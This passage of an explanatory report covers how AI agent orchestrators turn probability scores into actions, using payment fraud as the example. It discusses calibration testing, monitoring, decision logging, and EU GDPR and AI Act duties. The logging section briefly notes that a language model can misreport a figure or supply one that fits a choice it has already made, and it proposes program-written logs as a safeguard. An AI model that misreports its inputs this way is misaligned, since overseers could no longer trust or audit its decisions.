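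Extended reasoning narrowed these gaps, and blocking was no longer significantly better than giving instructions on each turn. In a test where the agent had to recognise from ordinary text that a task was due, showing the record worked at least as well as giving instructions or blocking actions. A smaller model did worse with blocking than with the conversation alone, because the program enforced its own mistaken judgements.

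Models can also fail to act on evidence that they have judged correctly. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant text. When the tool returned only irrelevant text, the models whose judgements they recorded called its results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 received five useless results in a row on 284 questions. It then answered only one of them on its own, but when a program made it answer at that point, it got 114 right from what it already knew.

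Stating this stopping rule in the prompt had at most a partial effect. Stating the search limit raised success for several models, and for Qwen2.5-7B it worked better than enforcing the stopping rule. But the smaller models usually answered only on their last permitted action. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues doubled the limit, these models made about twice as many calls with no gain in success. An orchestrator with a faulty detector could waste calls in the same way, even if it correctly reports the fault.

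### Giving the model a belief and letting it choose

A less restrictive design keeps the probabilities in a separate program but lets the language model choose the action. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this design in text games where the agent has to find hidden objects. If a mug is equally likely to be in any of five cupboards, each has a probability of 20%. When the agent finds one empty, the program raises the other four to 25%. The agent can query the program about where the mug might be before deciding where to look. Access to these probabilities improved performance, but the researchers wrote the program for each game by hand, so its probabilities were unusually reliable.

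*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) uses a classic puzzle with a tiger behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After listening once, opening the door that seems safe yields 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. If listening a second time gives the same result, the probability that this door is safe rises to 97%, and opening it yields about 6.7 points on average.

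GPT-4o opened a door immediately in all 40 runs, both when it saw only the latest reading and when it kept a written description of its beliefs. It chose the safe door in 32 runs. When a program supplied the exact probabilities, it usually listened again and succeeded in 38. This is weak evidence of a general benefit, because the same set-up succeeded in 21 of 25 runs in a smaller follow-up, and the points earned did not clearly differ on a larger task about attacking a computer network.

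Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, make a stronger case for leaving the choice to the model. In one of their tasks, an agent can answer a question directly or look up information first, which multiplies the reward by a discount γ. It should look up the information if

γ × chance of being right after the lookup ≥ chance of being right now

If γ is 0.9 and the agent would be right 80% of the time after a lookup, it should answer directly only when its current chance of being right is above 72%. In a simpler puzzle with a prize hidden in one of several boxes, even Qwen3-8B could follow the best policy when the prompt gave the probabilities and the model could reason before acting.

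The probabilities in the prompt have to be accurate. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence had an average calibration error of 0.618, which would make most decisions based on it unreliable. Ding and colleagues reduced the error to 0.029 by using other questions with known answers to recalibrate the confidence.

Vatsa and Eiers tested whether a model decides as well as its own estimates allow. In a simulated coding task with 46 possible states, Claude Opus 5.5 estimated how likely each action was to lead to each outcome. An algorithm that chose actions using these estimates finished in 29.9 minutes on average, the same as with the true probabilities. When Opus 5.5 chose the actions itself with a quick judgement, the task took 33.0 minutes. The older Claude Opus 5, which reasoned before each choice, took 32.2 minutes.

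Good probability estimates were therefore not enough for the models to choose well. But the gap was only 7% to 9%, and the probabilities may have been unusually easy for Opus to estimate because a Claude model had written the simulated task. If the result holds elsewhere, a language model could supply missing probabilities to a controller without making the final decision.

### Where a controller adds little

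A controller helps most when the work consists of choosing among known actions, such as how much stock to order. Vatsa and Eiers tested a controller on InventoryBench, a benchmark that includes real demand data from the clothing company H&M. The controller forecast demand and delivery times and ordered stock without calling a language model. It scored 0.625, compared with 0.538 for the best published method. On 60 randomly chosen cases, it scored 0.598, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.560 when given a standard ordering rule's recommendation. Better forecasts and better ordering decisions contributed about equally to the controller's advantage over the standard rule. However, the researchers had seen results on the whole benchmark while developing the forecasts, so the advantage may be smaller on new data.

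On coding problems from SymPy, a mathematics library, the controller's states determined only 15% to 22% of the agent's turns, compared with 98% of Opus's turns in telecom support. With the best version of the controller, the agent succeeded in 19 of 63 attempts, compared with 14 when it worked alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Stopping the agent at its first passing test also led to 19 successes. An earlier version of the controller only suggested when to stop, and the agent followed 6.5% of its suggestions. A company can estimate the possible savings in advance by running a draft controller on the agent's existing logs.

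Explicit probabilities don't guarantee a good decision rule. The system in *CreateScore* (Roy, 2026) uses a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, to screen job applications. A small language model assesses the criteria whose uncertainty is low, and a larger one assesses the rest. Roy set the uncertainty threshold so that the small model would handle 70% of decisions, which controls spending but doesn't reflect the harm of a wrong assessment. Roy concludes that the system reduces costs, but that its uncertainty measure must improve before anyone can claim that it identifies the ambiguous cases.

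A controller also takes work to build and maintain. In telecom support, using a controller saved $0.48 per conversation compared with Opus alone, so a controller that cost $1,000 to build would pay for itself after about 2,100 conversations. Controllers gave no improvement on two retail benchmarks, where the language model alone solved most tasks.

Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that prompting may be enough for short, low-stakes tasks in which mistakes are easy to correct. They also concede that little evidence shows the lack of an explicit probability model is what limits current agents. On Mozilla's test failures, Qwen did at least as well as the controller when its prompt contained the relevant prices and probabilities, which supports this objection.

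Proponents of these controllers reply that explicit beliefs become more useful as tasks grow longer, stakes rise and tools overlap. The arithmetic supports the point about overlap, because counting the same flag twice can change a decision from review to block. But no published experiment appears to compare a well-prompted current model with a belief-updating controller on a long task with several overlapping detectors.

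## Testing, monitoring and accounting for the decision

A company can test how its own orchestrator uses scores without waiting for published experiments. It can run the pipeline on prepared cases, with the actions disconnected from real payments, and change one input at a time. The same tests work when code makes the decision, although code should pass them every time.

### Changing one input at a time

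The examples below use the earlier costs of 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed fraud and 0.4 for a review. The orchestrator should therefore release payments with a fraud probability below 0.10, block those above 0.60 and send the rest to a person.

| What changes | Example | Correct response | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 up to 0.90 | Release, then review, then block | Share of decisions on the right side of each threshold; excess expected cost |
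| Live base rate | 2% falls to 0.4%, with a score of 0.30 calibrated at 2% | Review becomes release, because the corrected probability is 0.078 | Share of pairs that change correctly |
| Error bar | 0.25–0.35 becomes 0.05–0.65, with a mean of 0.30 | Still review | Share of pairs that change, minus the share that change between identical runs |
| Cost of a miss | 4 becomes 20 | Lower threshold falls to 0.02; upper threshold stays at 0.60 | Shift in each implicit threshold |
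| Cost of a false alarm | 1 becomes 2 | Upper threshold rises to 0.80; lower threshold stays at 0.10 | Shift in each implicit threshold |
| Nothing | Ten identical runs | The same action every time | Share of runs that depart from the most common action |

The base-rate test needs a second version in which the tool result includes a note that the score already reflects the live rate. In that version, the orchestrator should still send the payment to a person for review. An orchestrator that releases the payment in both versions is counting the base rate twice in the second, and one that sends it for review in both is leaving out the correction needed in the first.

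A wider error bar matters only if the orchestrator can gather more evidence, so engineers should run that test both with and without the option of calling another tool.

The score sweep is also limited, because it has a single right answer only when the case notes contain nothing that the narrow model hasn't already used. If the notes describe an obviously innocent payment, for example, an orchestrator that releases it despite a score of 0.90 may be reasoning well. When the notes add evidence, engineers can still check that a higher score never makes blocking less likely. To find out whether the orchestrator uses that evidence well, they need to compare its total cost with the fixed table's on real cases with known outcomes.

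### A worked example near the lower threshold

Suppose a company tests six scores around 0.10, using 50 different payments at each score. The results here are invented, and the orchestrator chose only between release and review. Excess cost is the expected cost of the chosen action minus that of the cheapest one. At a score of 0.14, for example, releasing a payment has an expected cost of 4 × 0.14 = 0.56 and reviewing it costs 0.40, so releasing it has an excess cost of 0.16.

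| Score | Correct action | Released, of 50 | Wrong decisions | Excess cost of each | Total excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Release | 50 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.06 | Release | 49 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.09 | Release | 47 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 0.11 | Review | 42 | 42 | 0.04 | 1.68 |
| 0.14 | Review | 28 | 28 | 0.16 | 4.48 |
| 0.18 | Review | 6 | 6 | 0.32 | 1.92 |

The orchestrator made the right choice for 220 of the 300 payments (73%), with an average excess cost of 0.028. More than half of its mistakes came at a score of 0.11, but these account for only a fifth of the excess cost because release and review cost almost the same at that score. A straight line between the last two rows crosses 50% at a score of about 0.145, which is the orchestrator's implicit threshold. This threshold would be correct if a miss cost about 2.8 instead of 4.

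Fifty payments per score give only a rough estimate. The 95% margin of error on 28 releases out of 50 is about 14 percentage points. As a rule of thumb, a margin of m requires about 1/m² cases when the true share is near one half, so a margin of 10 points requires about 100 cases and 5 points about 400. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a version that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 90% of the time, the company needs about 200 cases for each version. These cases should have scores near the threshold, because adding hundreds of payments scored 0.01 would raise the share of correct decisions without testing difficult ones.

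Repeated runs can't replace different cases. If the company runs 40 payments ten times each, it has 400 decisions, but runs of the same payment tend to agree. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the 400 decisions carry as much information as 400 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 73 independent ones. A few repeats are enough to measure how much decisions vary between runs, and the remaining runs are better used on new cases.

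### Checking calibration when the score is hidden

A sweep shows how an orchestrator responds to a score, but not whether the score is calibrated. Checking calibration usually requires the scores themselves, but some services reveal only whether a case's score is above a threshold. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) shows that one yes-or-no answer per labelled case is enough, provided the client can choose the threshold.

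Suppose a client wants to know whether payments scored between 0.2 and 0.4 are fraudulent about 30% of the time, the midpoint of the range. The client asks whether each of 1,000 payments scores at least 0.2, then whether each of a different 1,000 scores at least 0.4.

| | Score at least 0.2 | Score at least 0.4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Fraudulent payments | 120 | 80 | 40 |

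About 200 in every 1,000 payments score between 0.2 and 0.4, and 40 of those (20%) are fraudulent. The detector overestimates the risk for these payments by about 10 percentage points. Because they make up a fifth of all payments, they add 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 to the calibration error. The client repeats this calculation for the other score ranges and adds up the results, counting both overestimates and underestimates as positive.

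This estimate needs a larger sample than one made with visible scores. Plaud and colleagues prove that its squared error shrinks at least as fast as N^(−2/5), where N is the number of cases, compared with N^(−2/3) when the scores are visible. At those rates, halving the typical error takes 32 times as many cases instead of 8 times as many. Their simulations closely matched both rates.

A client that sees only whether each score reaches a threshold can also estimate the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). For each case, the client picks a threshold T uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and asks whether the score is at least T. It records a penalty of 2(1 − T) if a positive case scores below T, 2T if a negative case scores at or above T, and zero otherwise. The expected value of the average penalty is the Brier score. With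 1,000 cases, using these answers instead of the scores themselves adds at most 0.018 to the standard error.

The method also works for a language model that answers yes or no, if its provider lets users make one answer more likely by a chosen amount. Subtracting log(t / (1 − t)) from the model's internal score for "yes" makes it answer "yes" only when its original probability of "yes" was at least t. Plaud and colleagues tested this on four older open models with seven to nine billion parameters. With one query for each of 1,024 questions, they achieved over 98% of the improvement that temperature scaling gives when the probabilities are visible. Matching this result by reconstructing the hidden probabilities took five or six queries per question. Not every provider offers the setting, and the method also doesn't work with a detector that has one fixed threshold.

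### Monitoring after launch

A pipeline that passes its tests can fail later because the base rate changes, the narrow model gets a new version or the company replaces the language model.

Changes in the base rate are hard to see because outcomes arrive late. If customers have 90 days to report a fraud, the latest reliable fraud rate is three months old. The share of payments the detector flags is available immediately. If it normally flags 500 of 10,000 payments a day, then with only random variation the number would fall between about 457 and 543 on 95% of days, so 600 flags would mean something had changed. Comparing each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks helps to rule out weekly patterns.

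A rise in flags calls for a base-rate correction only if fraud has become more common. The rise could also come from a new mix of customers, or from another program that has started sending amounts in the wrong currency. The company should therefore have people check a sample of recent payments before changing the base rate in the code.

Blocked payments need their own sample, because blocking usually prevents the company from learning whether a payment was fraudulent. Having people investigate a random few per cent of them lets the company notice when the detector starts blocking honest customers. Checking calibration near the thresholds takes more data than the sweep does. Among payments scored close to 0.10, about 10% should be fraudulent, and estimating that share to within 2 percentage points takes about 860 labelled cases.

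When an agent makes many tool calls, pooling calibration results across a run can hide overconfidence at later stages. Lin and colleagues found this when they measured calibration at several checkpoints in runs of up to 50 steps, using four language models. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Monitoring should therefore report results separately for short and long investigations, and shouldn't rely on the agent's confidence to identify which runs are going wrong.

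Before switching to a new version of the narrow model, the company can score the same payments with both versions, check the new one's calibration and count the payments that would get a different action. The new version should go live with its own base-rate figures and thresholds.

If the language model chooses the action, replacing it means repeating all the sweeps, because implicit thresholds differ so much between models. Testing both models on the same cases makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose they disagree on 20 of 200 cases, and the new model chooses the more expensive action in 16 of those 20. If both models were equally inclined to choose that action, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Providers can also update a model without changing its name, so a small fixed set of test cases is worth running every day.

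### What to record for each decision

A useful log lets someone recalculate the decision months later. The program should write the numerical fields itself, because a language model can misreport a figure or supply one that fits a choice it has already made.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Raw score and narrow model version | 0.80, version 4.2 |
| Base rates used in the correction | 50% in calibration data, 2% live |
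| Corrected score | 0.075 |
| Thresholds and their version | Release below 0.10, block above 0.60, table 7 |
| Action under the rule | Release |
| Action taken | Review |
| Override and reason | The amount the detector received doesn't match the payment record |
| Who or what made the override | Orchestrator, with its language model and prompt versions |
| Outcome, added later | Customer reported fraud after 12 days |

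If the company records both actions, it can calculate whether overrides save money. It can also test a proposed threshold, but only on past cases where it knows the outcome. It can do neither if it logs only the final action, and it can't redo a faulty correction unless it also logs the raw score.

Logs need more detail when a case goes to a person. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions miss many failures in how people and AI systems work together, including failures of oversight. For a fraud review, the log could record whether the reviewer saw the score before forming an opinion, which evidence they opened and whether they changed the proposed action. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* similarly argues that a named reviewer with the authority to intervene, a defined trigger and a record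 of what happened can be proof of oversight, whereas an organisation chart is not.

### When producing a score counts as making the decision

European data protection law can hold the supplier of a score responsible for a decision that someone else carries out. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, according to Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it.

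SCHUFA, a German credit information company, calculates the probability that a person will repay and passes this score to banks. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on this practice in case C-634/21, *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023). According to the Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), SCHUFA was itself making an automated decision in so far as its clients gave the score a "determining role" in granting credit. The German court that referred the case had found that they did.

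The Court was concerned about a gap in legal protection. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes its reasoning that companies could get round Article 22 if the score were treated as a preparatory step and only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The Court also noted that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The ruling doesn't ban scoring, and it left the German court to assess whether national law contained a valid exception. The law firm Matheson suggests in *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* that the same reasoning could apply to suppliers in recruitment, healthcare and insurance, but only if their clients rely strongly on what they supply.

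When a bank's language model reads a credit agency's score and approves or refuses loans, a score sweep would be useful evidence of how strongly the bank relies on the score. If the language model refuses every applicant below a certain score, whatever else the file contains, the agency is probably making an automated decision. If the language model often departs from the score, the agency has a better defence, but this helps the bank little because a decision by its language model is still automated. The fraud examples are less clear, since stopping one card payment may not affect a customer significantly enough, while closing an account could.

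In a later ruling, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court held that a person subject to such a decision can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. The Court suggested that telling the person how different data would have changed the result could be enough. A company with an explicit rule and a complete log can calculate this, but if a language model decides without a fixed rule, the company would have to rerun the case with altered inputs, and the answer might vary from run to run.

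### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose. The Bank of Finland lists AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. According to Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, that exception requires fraud detection to be the system's main purpose. A payment-fraud orchestrator would therefore usually fall outside this category.

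The same technique can be high-risk in other uses. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of AI that flags applications for public benefits as possibly fraudulent. It is high-risk even though a person then investigates the flagged applications, because a flag can delay or stop a payment. A credit agency's scoring system is also high-risk when other companies use its scores to decide on loans. But a chatbot that only looks up facts for a benefits officer, such as an applicant's age, can be exempt if the officer checks the information.

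The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. These dates now apply:

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
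| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly from that date |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including existing ones | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Replacing the language model in an existing credit orchestrator could plausibly count as a significant change in design, especially if that model chooses the action.

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own orchestrator can be both. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. The article doesn't list specific fields for most systems, and it never mentions scores or thresholds, so a log with the fields above would go further than its wording.

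The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Six months may be enough to learn which payments were fraudulent, but a borrower can default years after taking out a loan, so a lender that deleted its logs after six months could not check its scores against later defaults. Deployers must also monitor the system, tell people when it helps to make decisions about them, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following existing rules on financial governance, and they keep the logs with the records those rules require.

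Adding a human reviewer at the end of the process is not enough for oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a design that lets the people in charge interpret the output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop the system. Article 26 adds that they need training, authority and support. Reviewers who receive only the orchestrator's recommendation would struggle to exercise this oversight, so they also need to see the corrected score, the threshold and the disputed fact.

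The European Commission's *Article 15* requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their life, and requires their instructions to declare that accuracy and the metrics used. The article doesn't mention calibration. A provider could declare a high AUC for a score that greatly overstates every risk, or a precision that holds only at the base rate in its own test. Buyers who intend to apply a cost-based threshold should also ask for calibration results and the base rate. For systems that keep learning in use, the article also requires measures against feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape later inputs. One example is an alert system that learns from alerts it closed without anyone checking them.

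The details of the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems are still unsettled. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard for these systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development. Providers must have a plan for monitoring their systems after sale. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives 2 September 2027 as the Commission's deadline for publishing guidance and a template for that plan, three months before the first postponed duties take effect.
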